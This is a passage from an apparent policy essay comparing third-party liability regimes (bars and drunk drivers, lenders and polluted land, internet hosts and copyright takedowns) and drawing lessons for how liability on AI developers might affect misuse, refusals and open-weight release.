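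A developer's records can connect a hosted model to an attack, but victims may never be able to prove which downloaded model a criminal ran. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to release model weights openly, even though they then have less control over misuse. This incentive exists under both strict liability and negligence, but it is weaker under negligence because a court may decide that releasing the model openly was itself careless.

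A negligence rule also adds to public knowledge, because to prove carelessness, victims' lawyers must investigate what the company knew and how it made its decisions. These investigations have helped prompt recalls of dangerous cars. Lawyers have less reason to investigate under strict liability, where they don't have to prove fault. A developer accused of negligence can also use its testing as a defence, as OpenAI did in its answer to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Whether a test report helps or hurts the developer can depend on whether it acted on the findings.

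Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mostly from other industries, so it shows that AI safety testing could plausibly decline, but not that it has. Developers also have reasons to test, because they want to protect their reputations and avoid disasters. He suggests that legislatures could add extra damages for developers that cause harm after failing to look for the risk or to employ independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their models' risks and should empower outsiders to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

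## Bars and drunk drivers

Dram shop liability lets the victim of a drunk driver sue the business that sold the driver alcohol. Most American states have some version of it. It is a useful test of gatekeeper liability because the bartender meets the customer in person, and because researchers have measured what happened to bars and road deaths where the law applied.

### Who pays

Until the 1970s, American courts almost always rejected these claims. According to the *Texas Liquor Liability Practice Manual* (2024), judges reasoned that drinking the alcohol, not selling it, caused the injuries. *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems* (Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues, 1990), a study for the federal road safety agency, describes how the campaign against drunk driving changed this. Courts began to apply ordinary negligence law, since a crash is a foreseeable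 result of serving someone who is already drunk. The victim can now usually sue the bar as well as the driver if the bar served someone who was obviously drunk or under age.

States differ widely on the details. In Florida, the victim has to prove what the bartender knew about the driver (Rabb 2026, *A Challenged Man Took the Fall for a Crash*). Alabama is much harsher on sales to minors. *Walmart fooled by fake ID, must pay $900K in fatal DUI case* (Fisher 2026) reports that the company owed a widow $900,000 because a clerk failed to spot a 20-year-old's forged licence. This comes close to strict liability, since a good forgery can fool a careful clerk.

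Police usually know who the drunk driver is, so the victim's problem is mostly the driver's lack of money. Compulsory car insurance typically covers tens of thousands of dollars per injured person, while a death or permanent disability can lead to an award in the millions. Some drivers have no insurance. CRC Group's *Last Call for Coverage* describes a South Carolina case in which an uninsured driver left a bar and severely injured a police officer.

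A small bar may also be uninsured and unable to pay a judgment, so suing it gains the victim little. South Carolina's legislature responded in 2017 by requiring businesses that serve alcohol after 5 p.m. to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance.

The share of damages a bar must pay also varies. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole award from any one liable party. South Carolina once applied this rule so strictly that a bar 1% at fault could owe 100% of the damages, according to *Not Perfect, But Progress*, from the business newsletter Who's On The Move. Other states cap what victims can recover. *DC bill would cap liquor liability payouts at $500,000* (Santiago, 2026) describes a bill before the Washington, DC, council that would limit damages for losses such as pain and suffering but not for medical bills or lost wages.

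Holder and colleagues argue that caps on damages and the abolition of joint and several liability both weaken a bar's reason to be careful. This is a legal judgement and they did not measure the effect, but it fits Shavell's model. A cap below the harm gives a wealthy bar the same incentives as a poor one.

### Traffic deaths

Texas provided an unusually clear test because the threat of liability arrived suddenly. Nobody had established that a Texas bar could be liable before victims filed two widely reported lawsuits, in January 1983 and November 1984. *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries* (Wagenaar and Holder, 1991) examined monthly counts of single-vehicle night-time injury crashes, a common stand-in for drunk driving, from 1978 to 1988. After adjusting for crash trends in other states and for new Texas laws on drunk driving, seat belts and the drinking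 age, it found that these crashes fell by 6.5% after the first lawsuit and by a further 5.3% after the second.

The falls came when the victims filed their lawsuits, years before the higher courts ruled on them, probably because the publicity alarmed bar owners. An effect of publicity alone should have faded with the news coverage, but a sudden and permanent fall fitted the figures better than a temporary one. The method cannot rule out some other change in Texas in the same months. The researchers also hoped to study North Carolina, where courts accepted dram shop claims at about the same time, but a major drunk-driving law took effect there so soon afterwards that they could not separate the two effects.

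*Alcohol Control Policies and Motor Vehicle Fatalities* (Chaloupka, Saffer and Grossman, 1991) compared states with and without dram shop laws, using data on 48 states from 1982 to 1988. It estimated that a dram shop law would cut all traffic deaths by about 5 to 6%, roughly as much as a drinking age of 21, and that suspending drunk drivers' licences for a year would cut them by 9%.

Frank Sloan and colleagues extended the comparison to 1990 in a 1994 paper. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, the evidence table for an American public-health review, gives their results as 6.7% fewer traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20, 5.7% fewer among those aged 21 to 24 and 4.4% fewer among those aged 25 to 64.

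That review, published in 2011, covered eleven studies. Six of them estimated the effect on alcohol-related traffic deaths, with a median fall of 6.4% and a range from 3.7% to 11.3%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies mostly compare the same 48 states in the 1980s and early 1990s. States that made bars liable may also have been fighting drunk driving in other ways.

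Ruhm's *Alcohol Policies and Highway Vehicle Fatalities* (1996) examines this problem in the same states and years as Chaloupka and his colleagues. His estimates varied a good deal with reasonable changes to the statistical model. Once he allowed for local campaigns, other new laws and the state of the economy, he found that most alcohol rules had little or no effect on traffic deaths. Dram shop laws may be an exception, since The Community Guide calculates from his paper that they reduced night-time deaths by 7.5%.

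Newer evidence is scarce. A 2024 review, *Area-Level Social Determinants of Alcohol-Related Mortality*, still relied on data from 1982 to 1988 for the effects of these laws. Dram shop liability probably reduced deaths by a few per cent in the 1980s, but its effect may be different now that drunk customers can use a phone to order a ride home.

One of the reviewed studies, by Emily Stout and colleagues, offers some evidence of how dram shop laws worked, based on surveys of drinkers from 1984 to 1995. The laws were associated with about 4% lower odds of drunk driving but no clear change in heavy drinking. In states that also let adult drinkers sue the bar for their own injuries, heavy drinking and drunk driving were both more common.

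### What changed inside the bars

In *Liability, Risk Perceptions, and Precautions at Bars*, Sloan, Liang and colleagues (2000) surveyed the owners and managers of 778 bars by telephone. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a lawsuit or an official penalty would be if they served drunk adults or minors. A strict dram shop law raised the probability that an owner thought a lawsuit "very likely" by about 7 percentage points. Each extra point on the lawsuit rating raised the probability that a bar had written serving procedures by 5 percentage points, that it checked job applicants' references by 4, and that it forbade staff to drink at work by 2. Fear of the police or of liquor regulators mostly had no such effect.

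Nervous owners might both expect lawsuits and take more precautions, whatever the law. To account for this, the researchers measured how much each owner feared other penalties, such as citations for overcrowding. Most of the results held, but expecting a lawsuit no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether owners helped drunk customers, such as by taking their car keys or finding them a ride. This weakens the support for the theory, because these precautions are the most likely to prevent a crash.

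Holder and colleagues analysed an earlier mail survey and found larger differences in how bars served alcohol. In states where bars faced high liability, 50% of respondents refused drunk customers more than once or twice a month, compared with 34% in low-liability states. Promotions with cheap drinks, such as happy hours, were offered by 9% in high-liability states and 30% in low-liability states. But bars in both groups trained their servers and checked customers' ages equally often. Fewer than 12% of the businesses replied, so careful businesses may be overrepresented.

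Server training does not always work. *Professional Development to Improve Responsible Beverage Service Training* (2024) describes it as effective in some cases. Oregon's legislature made it mandatory, and *Mandated Server Training and Alcohol-Involved Traffic Crashes* (Holder and Wagenaar) linked that requirement to fewer crashes. In 1987, Texas instead gave bars immunity if they required their staff to attend approved courses. This safe harbour encourages training, but it may leave a bar with little reason to do anything else.

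Insurers can reward careful bars as well. In the survey by Sloan and colleagues, 18% of bars had an insurer that offered a discount for server training, and those bars trained their staff more thoroughly. Many insurers look at little beyond alcohol sales, according to Andrew Reina, who founded a South Carolina insurer that sends inspectors to bars unannounced. Claims Journal's *Can Captive's Hands-On Vetting of Bars Provide Answer to SC Liquor Liability* (2026) reports that he turned down one applicant after watching a young customer order ten jello shots at a dollar each. He offered to cover another business for $23,000 a year when its best quote elsewhere was $42,000. His company had signed up only 39 establishments, and one insurance agent doubted that it could keep up such laborious checks.

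### Did bars become too cautious?

None of these studies counts the sober customers whom bars wrongly refused. More evidence exists that liability closed bars or shortened their hours, and most of it comes from South Carolina. CHStoday's *The impact rising Liquor Liability Insurance costs are having on Lowcountry businesses* reports that a veterans' club closed after its premium rose from $9,500 to $69,000, and that a magic theatre also closed. In ProgramBusiness' *South Carolina Bars Cut Hours as Lawmakers Debate Liquor Liability Insurance Reform*, a bar owner complains that he has to close earlier despite thirty years of good service. Owners had an interest in blaming the law while they lobbied to change it, but premiums like these would close many small businesses.

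However, high premiums do not prove that the law made bars pay too much. The South Carolina Department of Insurance's *Status Report on the South Carolina Commercial Liability Insurance Market* (2024) found that insurers lost about $1.77 for every dollar of liquor liability premium from 2017 to 2022. For 2022 alone, they expected to spend $2.90 on claims and expenses for each dollar they earned, so even the premiums that drove bars out of business covered only about a third of the cost of the insurance. The same insurers had made money over time in neighbouring states.

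If careless service had caused all the harm behind those claims, some of the closures would have been desirable. But a bar that was 1% at fault could owe the entire award, and an insurer that based premiums on alcohol sales would charge a careful bar about as much as a careless one. A bar therefore could not save itself by serving more carefully, and closing early was one of the few ways left to reduce its costs. The law probably did make bars in South Carolina too cautious, though nobody has measured by how much.

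South Carolina changed its rules for claims arising after January 1, 2026. News From The States reports that servers must now take a training course, and that bars can carry less insurance if they scan customers' IDs, close before midnight or sell more food. The reform also ended the rule that a bar only 1% at fault could be liable for all the damages. A bar's liability is now more proportionate to its fault, but if the driver cannot pay, the victim may have to bear the driver's share. *South Carolina bars and restaurants struggle to afford liability Insurance* (Titus, 2026) reports that premiums were still climbing in April, although four months is too short to judge the effect on claims.

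### Kraakman's conditions at the bar

Dram shop liability satisfies Kraakman's four conditions fairly well. Drunk driving is serious, and the threat of prison, a lost licence or their own death does not deter all drunk drivers. Sloan, Stout and colleagues, in *Drinkers, Drivers, and Bartenders*, conclude that tort law reduces accidents more than criminal penalties do. A bar also has little private incentive to refuse service, because it earns money from the next drink while strangers on the road bear most of the danger.

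Refusing service is less certain to stop a customer from drinking more, since he can walk to another bar or drink at home. But every bar in the state faces the same law, and a drunk man who only wants another beer is unlikely to plan an elaborate way around it. Detecting drunkenness takes little effort because the bartender has to look at the customer anyway, though it is harder in a crowded room or when someone arrives after drinking elsewhere.

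### Bartenders and AI developers

An AI developer can refuse the next request much as a bartender can refuse the next drink. A chatbot's developer may also have months of records on a user, while a bartender watches a customer for only an evening. A shop that sells bottles to take away has less control than a bar because it sees the buyer only at the till, and the developer of an open-weight model has even less.

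A bartender can often see that a customer is drunk, and drunkenness is what makes driving dangerous. An AI developer has no sign of danger as clear as slurred speech, because a dual-use request looks the same whoever sends it. Bars also deal mainly with one kind of accident and know several ways to prevent it, such as serving water or calling a taxi. A general-purpose model can contribute to fraud, hacking or poisoning, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

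A bar's mistaken refusals also do less harm than a chatbot's. A sober customer whom the bartender refuses loses one drink, and hardly anyone else is worse off. The bar loses the sale, so it has some reason to avoid the mistake. A chatbot's mistaken refusals can harm outsiders much more, so a liability rule that makes bars only slightly too cautious could do more damage if legislators applied it to AI.

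Most drunk drivers are careless and do not intend to hurt anyone. A teenager with a forged licence is the customer most like a malicious AI user, because he sets out to deceive the bar. The evidence is mixed on whether liability makes bars better at stopping such customers. Holder and colleagues found that bars facing high liability checked IDs no more often than others. In Sloan's comparison of states, however, traffic deaths fell most among people aged 18 to 20, though many states were also raising the drinking age that decade.

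## Lenders and polluted land

A bartender's main power over a customer is to stop serving him, but a bank can also charge a risky business more for a loan or require it to take precautions as a condition of lending. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, American banks did not know whether they would have to pay to clean up land that their borrowers had polluted. Economists disagreed about whether making banks liable would make their borrowers more careful or less.

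### The Fleet Factors ruling

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as CERCLA or Superfund, in 1980, after the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. The act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a site and recover the cost from its owners and operators, among others. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) explains that this liability is strict, joint and several, and has no upper limit. Cleaning up a site cost $25 million to $30 million on average in 1995, enough to bankrupt many polluters.

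The Act exempted lenders that held a claim on a property only as security for a loan and did not participate in managing it. Courts disagreed about what counted as participating. In 1985, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that a lender was exempt if it stayed out of the borrower's day-to-day operations. A year later, another court made a Maryland bank pay as the owner of land it had foreclosed on (Boyer and Laffont, 1995, *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*).

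The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, went much further in May 1990. In *United States v. Fleet Factors*, it held that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in the borrower's finances to have the capacity to influence how he handled hazardous waste, even if it never did so. Lenders routinely inspect their collateral and attach conditions to loans, so the ruling could expose many of them to liability. The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts* reported in June that a congressional committee chairman was already holding a hearing on his bill to protect them.

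The EPA issued a rule in 1992 to limit lenders' liability, but another appeals court struck it down because the agency had no authority to decide the matter. Congress settled the question in September 1996 with the Lender Liability Act. A lender is no longer liable merely because it could influence the borrower. To be liable, it must take control of the site's environmental compliance or run the site as a manager would. The Act also created a safe harbour for lenders that inspect a site, write environmental conditions into the loan or require the borrower to deal with a leak.

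### How a liable lender can make a borrower careless

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) models a lender, a victim and a firm that might be unable to pay for an accident. It finds that making the lender liable can cause more accidents.

Suppose a project returns 100 if no accident happens and nothing otherwise. The borrower has no money of his own and needs a loan of 48. A precaution would take him time and effort worth 3 and cut the probability of an accident from 30% to 20%. An accident would do 60 of harm to the neighbours. Banks compete for his business, so each charges only enough to break even.

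If the bank is not liable, it asks for 60 in repayment, which it expects to receive 80% of the time. The borrower keeps 40 if no accident happens. The precaution raises the chance of that by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 4 to him, and he takes it.

Now suppose that the bank must pay for the harm. Even if the borrower takes the precaution, the bank expects to pay 12 in damages (20% of 60), so it raises the repayment to 75. The borrower's stake in avoiding an accident falls from 40 to 25. The precaution is now worth only 2.5 to him, less than it costs, so he drops it. A bank that foresees this will charge about 94 to cover the higher risk, which leaves him with less than 6.

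A bank that is liable for accidents requires a higher repayment from the borrower. He pays it only if the project succeeds, because an accident already leaves him with nothing. The bank's liability therefore gives him less to lose from an accident, and in Shavell's model people with less to lose take less care.

Pitchford's result depends on the lender responding only by charging more for the loan. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) concludes from the wider literature that extending liability to a third party can help when that party can control what the injurer does, but can make matters worse when it cannot monitor or control the injurer.

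### Lenders that can inspect

A bank that can check whether the borrower takes the precaution can make the loan depend on it. In the example, it would ask for a repayment of 75 with the precaution or about 94 without it. The borrower expects to gain 17 with the precaution, after paying for it, and only 4 without it, so he accepts the condition. The neighbours are also better off, because accidents are rarer and the bank pays for those that happen.

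The table compares the possible rules. Net social value is the project's expected return minus the loan, the precaution and the expected harm.

| Lender's liability | Repayment | Borrower's stake | Accident probability | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20% | 17 |
| Half the harm | 67.5 | 32.5 | 20% | 17 |
| All the harm, precaution unseen | about 94 | about 6 | 30% | 4 |
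| All the harm, precaution required | 75 | 25 | 20% | 17 |

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1997) reaches a similar conclusion. If the bank knows everything about the firm's activities, full liability gives it a reason to finance only worthwhile projects and to insist on proper care.

Most banks know less than that, but they may still be able to reward care indirectly. If small spills are visible, and the measures that prevent them also prevent disasters, a bank can charge more after a small spill and less after a clean year. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington generalised Pitchford's model in 2001 to allow more flexible contracts, and argued that the lender's wealth could then often reduce the judgment-proof problem. Replying to his critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a lender's wealth and bargaining power reduce the perverse effect.

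Bargaining power affects who absorbs the cost of liability. A lender in a competitive market earns no spare profit, so it has to pass the cost on. Dieter Balkenborg showed in 2001 that the result can reverse if the lender is powerful enough to take most of the project's profit. Such a lender can afford to lower the repayment. Once accidents cost it money, it may do so to give the borrower more reason to avoid them, provided that the liability and the accident risk are not too large. edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* describes research that also favours low lender liability where banks compete hard and quite high liability where they do not.

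### Why partial liability can be better

When the bank cannot see whether the borrower takes the precaution, it can still bear some liability without making him careless. In the example, he takes the precaution as long as his stake exceeds 30, so the bank can owe up to 40 of the 60. Making the bank liable for half therefore keeps him careful and gives the neighbours some compensation.

Making the bank liable for half the harm also discourages loans to bad projects. Suppose a second project returns only 70 but is otherwise the same. It would cost society 7 more than it is worth with the precaution and 17 more without it. A bank with no liability would still finance it for a repayment of about 69, and the borrower would skip the precaution because he would have almost nothing at stake. A bank liable for half the harm would need a repayment of about 81, more than the project could return, so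 it would refuse the loan. Half liability therefore gives the right result for both projects. No liability lets the bad one go ahead, and full liability makes the good one more dangerous.

Pitchford found that partial liability is the most efficient rule in his model, and that requiring the owner to put in a minimum amount of his own money is equivalent. An owner who invests more borrows less, so he keeps more of the return and has a larger stake in avoiding an accident. Boyer and Laffont's 1995 review covers three models, including Pitchford's and their own. Partial liability is preferable to full liability in all three, though for different reasons.

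The right fraction is hard to find, however, and may not exist. Boyer and Laffont (1994) showed that the liability needed to make a bank ensure proper care can be so high that the bank will not finance the project. One half, which works in the example, would be too much if the precaution cost 3.5 instead of 3. A court that knows neither the cost of precautions nor the borrower's profits could easily choose the wrong fraction.

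### Did banks stop lending?

After *Fleet Factors*, many banks became more reluctant to lend to businesses whose land might be contaminated, and they blamed the law. Their reluctance does not by itself show that they were too cautious, because the liability is meant to encourage banks to take steps such as testing the soil before they lend.

Multinational Monitor (1991) was sceptical of the banks. The president of the New York State Bankers Association testified that banks were avoiding many small-business loans because of Superfund, but he gave only one example of a refusal. A consumer group dismissed the warnings of scarce loans as lobbying. The banks certainly wanted the law changed, but one witness's lack of examples is weak evidence that refusals were rare.

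Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability* quotes a 1990 brief in which the lender's side asked the Supreme Court to review the case. They also predicted that old industrial land would lie abandoned and more firms would go bankrupt, because a bank that helped a struggling borrower would risk paying for a clean-up. The Court declined to hear the case.

### What happened to pollution

Bellon studied what happened when the 1996 Act removed the liability. The Act made the biggest difference in the Eleventh Circuit, where *Fleet Factors* had exposed lenders most. He combined EPA and Census records on about 3,400 factories from 1992 to 1999, 250 of them in that circuit, and compared changes in pollution there with changes in the rest of the country.

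Factories in the Eleventh Circuit polluted more after lenders were relieved of liability. If Pitchford's effect had been the stronger one, loans should have become cheaper and borrowers more careful. The factories' on-site releases of the kinds CERCLA covers rose by about 13% relative to those of factories elsewhere. The proportion that broke hazardous-waste rules in a given year rose by 2.5 percentage points, about a fifth of the average rate. The factories also became 37% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. A newer version of the study, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), estimates that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7%.

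Bellon found no significant change in production, so higher output does not explain the increase in releases. Air pollution, which CERCLA does not regulate, also did not change significantly. The increase was larger among firms that were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy, and for chemicals that cause cancer. While banks were liable, they had the most reason to watch these borrowers and chemicals, so this pattern suggests that they had been watching and then stopped.

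The newer version also finds that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans and may have shortened them. A bank that lends for two years instead of ten can refuse to renew sooner, which gives the borrower a reason to keep his site clean. The first step in Pitchford's argument, that liability makes loans more expensive, therefore seems right. But the borrowers polluted less, probably because banks could inspect factories and set terms as well as prices.

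In this comparison, all the affected factories were in three neighbouring states, so some other change there in 1996 could have produced the same pattern. Bellon checked twelve measures of state taxes, economic conditions and public finances for such a change and found nothing significant. The result for violations is less reliable than the others because it changes sign if the analysis does not allow for separate trends among different kinds of firm.

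Bellon's study also provides little evidence about customers whom banks wrongly refused. The average factory in his sample employed about 590 people, and he had no good data on loans. A petrol station that could not borrow, or a business that never opened, would not appear in his figures. Employment at the factories rose by about 2% after the Act, so lender liability may have reduced employment somewhat, but its effect on the small firms the banks cited in their complaints remains unclear.

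### Developers and their business customers

AI developers often sell access to their models to companies that build products with them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Even when the developer is not liable, it has some reason to make its model safer, because firms will pay more for a model that lowers their accident costs. It may still invest too little, since bargaining leaves the firms with part of the benefit.

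In an appendix, Tsoy finds that moving some of this existing liability to the developer leaves investment and profits unchanged. Suppose a chatbot saves the travel agency 30 a month but its mistakes cost the agency 10, so the agency will pay up to 20 for it. If the law makes the developer liable for 4 of the 10, the agency will pay up to 24, and the developer needs 4 more to cover its new costs. The fee rises by 4 and both companies earn the same as before. Halving the mistakes would still save the two companies 5 in total, so they have the same reason to invest in safety.

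In this version of the model, the developer and the firm bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety measures. The developer is like a bank that can make precautions a condition of its loan. If the developer could not see or influence those measures, a firm that bore less of the cost of its accidents might take less care.

The outcome also differs when liability is new, meaning that somebody outside the two companies used to bear the loss. In Tsoy's model, total safety investment depends on the product

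(1 − a − w)b.

Here 1 is the highest price that any consumer would pay for the firm's product, a is the cost per unit that remains however well the model is trained, w is the cost of running the model, and b is the accident cost that more safety training can reduce. New liability for the developer changes the product to

(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′),

where a′ is the part of the new liability that training cannot remove and b′ is the part that it can reduce.

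Suppose a + w = 0.5 and b = 0.1, so the original product is 0.05. If a′ is 0.01 and b′ is 0.05, the product rises to about 0.074, and the companies invest more in safety. If a′ is 0.1 and b′ is 0.01, the product falls to 0.044, and they invest less. Liability for unavoidable accidents makes the business smaller and less profitable, so the companies gain less from making it safer.

Making a developer pay for an insolvent customer's accidents usually creates new liability in this sense, because the customer could never have paid and the victims were bearing the loss. Tsoy's result about splitting liability therefore does not show that developer liability would be pointless in such cases. Tsoy's model also does not show whether developer liability would lead to too many refusals, because it assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and it leaves out catastrophes.

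Pitchford's effect could still weaken the customer's own incentives. A start-up that spends much of its revenue on access to a model resembles his borrower, because a higher fee leaves it less profit to lose after an accident. The effect is tiny for the programmer with $30,000 in the earlier example. If his subscription rises by $20 a month, he has $240 less to lose over a year, and checking the agent's commands is worth $446.40 to him instead of $450.

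Like a bank, a developer can also set conditions. It could require customers to run its agents where they cannot reach other people's files, and for a hosted model it could often check compliance from its own records. It would be much harder to tell whether the programmer reads each command before he approves it. The law should be careful not to discourage such checks. Boyer and Laffont point out that a bank that monitored a borrower closely could become liable as an "operator" of the site. A rule that made AI developers liable only if they monitored their customers would similarly discourage them from monitoring.

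### Why a higher price does not stop a criminal

Lender liability works partly by making loans more expensive for risky borrowers, since banks can tell a petrol station from a bookshop and charge the petrol station more. An AI developer usually cannot tell an extortionist from a student learning about network security, so it charges them the same. If liability raises that price, it may drive out only the student, as Hamdani warned.

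Conditions also work less well against criminals. A factory owner pollutes to save the cost of preventing it, and he will give up that saving if he needs the loan badly enough. An extortionist profits from the harm itself, so he would have no reason to use the service under a condition that prevented the harm, and he will pretend to comply or go elsewhere.

A deposit that users forfeit for misuse would deter a student more than a fee would, because he would get the money back only if he behaved. It would work much like Pitchford's requirement that owners invest their own money. But to deter a $50,000 crime that the developer detects half the time, the deposit would have to be about $100,000, which hardly any student could afford.

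## Internet companies and anonymous users

Since the 1990s, internet companies have served many people whom they cannot tell apart and whom victims can seldom usefully sue. Someone who shares pirated music may be a teenager with no money, and someone who posts a libel may have given a false name. Under American copyright law, a company that stores users' files can lose its protection from liability if it ignores complaints about those files. For most other wrongs, Congress gave internet companies almost complete immunity in 1996, but in 2018 it removed part of that immunity for sites that facilitate sex trafficking.

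### Notice and takedown

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created safe harbours for companies whose users infringe copyright. The best known covers hosts, which store material that users post. If a copyright owner notifies a host that a particular file infringes, the host must remove it promptly to stay protected. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the host also loses protection if it knows about a specific infringing file and leaves it up, but that it has no duty to look for such files. Internet access providers do not have to take anything down, because they only carry data, but like hosts they must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

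Users have some protection against bad notices. A host is immune from a lawsuit by the user only if it tells him that it has removed his file, and restores the file if he objects and the copyright owner does not sue. A copyright owner who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages. But a host that follows these steps risks nothing by obeying a mistaken notice, whereas it could be sued for rejecting a valid one. One of the main criticisms of the DMCA in Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (2002) is that this immunity encourages hosts to ignore the value of what they remove.

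Hamdani nevertheless sees a good reason to make copyright owners search for infringing copies, since they can recognise their own songs and films more easily than a host can. But he would require hosts to search for child pornography, because they are better placed to find it than the victims or the state.

### How many notices are wrong?

Google received only 734 takedown notices in the few years after March 2002, according to a review of the research by CREATe, a British copyright research centre. In six months of 2013, its search engine received 108 million takedown requests. *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) describes a close examination of a representative sample of about 1,800 of these requests, and *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) gives the full results. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material at the link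 was plainly not the work the sender was complaining about. About 28% raised some question about their validity, for example because the use might have been lawful.

If the sample was representative, 4.2% amounts to about 4.5 million clearly mistaken requests in six months. The 28% is a weaker measure of error, because a doubtful request may still be correct. News reports used it to claim that almost 30% of all piracy notices were faulty. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the researchers examined only notices in a public archive called Lumen, most of which went to Google. The figures also count requests rather than removals. Google could reject a bad request, and a host could remove lawful material without receiving a request.

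Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) found that errors in automated takedown notices were mostly misidentified works, while notices from small copyright owners more often rested on a doubtful legal claim. Better matching software could prevent many of the misidentifications, and it has probably improved since 2013. It would do less to stop an author who thinks copyright entitles him to suppress a bad review.

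Some large companies also went further than the DMCA required. Urban and colleagues report that a few replaced notice and takedown with filters that screen material automatically. Filters can save a company the cost of handling millions of complaints, so their use does not prove that fear of liability made these companies too cautious.

### Why a host may remove too much

Hamdani argues that hosts overblock, removing lawful material along with unlawful material, because they gain very little from each lawful item they store. In his example, a customer posts photographs on a website, each worth 200 to the customer. One in ten infringes copyright and does 1,000 of harm to the copyright owner. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. Either filter costs 20 per photograph. The customer pays a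 fixed fee for storage and has no money to compensate anyone.

| | Net value to society per photograph | Host's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A | 120 | 70 |
| Filter B | 110 | 60 |

Filter A is best for society, but the host chooses filter B. With filter B, the host pays 10 less in damages, and it loses nothing when it deletes a lawful photograph because the customer still pays the same fee.

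Reducing the damages for each infringing photograph does not solve this problem. With a fixed fee, filter B costs the host less than filter A however low the damages are. If they fall below about 333, the host stops filtering.

Hamdani thinks lower penalties can work if the host receives a share of the customer's revenue, since it then loses money whenever it removes something. He suggests a share of 10% and a penalty of no more than 200. That would stop the host from preferring filter B but would not make it buy filter A. At a penalty of 200, the host would break even with no filter and lose 11 with either filter. His remedy works in this example only if the host keeps at least 22% of the revenue. With a share of 30% and a penalty of 500, it earns 12 from filter A, 11 from filter B and 10 from no filter. A court would have trouble finding the right penalty without already knowing which filter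 was best.

Competition may limit overblocking if customers leave a host that deletes too much. But customers may not know how strict other hosts are, and they also care about price and speed. Universities face even less competition over internet access, since hardly anyone chooses a university for its network. When the band Metallica sued Yale in April 2000 because students were using the music-sharing service Napster, Yale blocked Napster almost immediately. In a survey of fifty universities that September, 34% were blocking it. Others refused after the press took an interest, citing censorship and academic freedom. The blocks were not necessarily a mistake, since much of the copying on Napster was illegal. But publicity evidently gave universities a reason to consider their students' interests as well as the risk of a lawsuit.

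### Lichtman and Posner's case for liability

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), Lichtman and Posner argue that internet access providers should bear some liability for viruses and other malicious programs that spread through their networks. The people who write these programs are hard to trace, and one program can do billions of dollars of damage, far more than its author could pay. An access provider can notice when a home computer suddenly starts sending thousands of identical messages, and can slow or cut its connection. It can also require customers to keep their security software up to date.

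Lichtman and Posner reply to Hamdani's claim that providers do not capture the full value of what their customers do. They answer that this is true of most sellers, because most buyers value a product at more than its price. In their view, the real difficulty is that internet use also benefits people other than the user, and the government should encourage those benefits with a subsidy. A restaurant brings customers to neighbouring shops, but that does not justify exempting it from the health code. They also point out that viruses drive people off the internet, so immunity for providers would not necessarily keep more people online.

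Lichtman and Posner's answer addresses the price of internet access better than the removal of lawful material. A host that doubles its fixed fee captures more of the value of its service, but it still loses nothing by deleting one lawful photograph. The tax break they suggest, based on the host's number of subscribers, has the same weakness.

This may not matter much for malicious programs, however, because software can often recognise them without anyone reading a private message, and delaying a few harmless programs by mistake does little damage. Lichtman and Posner accept that speech is different. Whether a statement is defamatory depends on context and on facts the provider doesn't know. They also doubt that a telephone company should be liable for crank calls, because it would have to intrude on many ordinary calls to prevent them. Hamdani's argument is therefore more persuasive for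 photographs and opinions, and Lichtman and Posner's is more persuasive for viruses.

They also leave copyright largely out of their argument. Access providers had their own reason to fight viruses, which drove customers away. But providers would probably do little about piracy unless the law required it, because free pirated music was one of the main reasons people bought fast connections in 2004.

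### Grokster and the design of a service

Hamdani notes that overblocking is much less likely when companies are liable only for material they know to be illegal, because they don't have to guess whether other material is illegal. But companies can then protect themselves by not looking for illegal material. The New York Times reported in 1999 that the auction site eBay avoided screening listings before they appeared because knowing about illegal sales could make it liable.

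A company can also design its service so that it cannot control users. Napster kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. It shut down because it could not comply with court orders to block infringing files. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed software that let users find one another's files without a central index. Once people had installed the software, neither company could control what they shared.

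In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright. The evidence was that the defendants had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used their software. The Court added that the failure to filter would not have been enough on its own.

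*Grokster* therefore gives a company a reason to be careful about how it advertises, but little reason to build safeguards. An AI developer that releases an open-weight model gives up control over its users, as Grokster did. Lichtman and Posner argue that courts should be suspicious when a company chooses to give up control. This seems right when the company does so to avoid liability, but some companies have better reasons. A developer may publish a model so that researchers can study it or hospitals can run it without sending patients' records elsewhere.

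### Cox and the account holder

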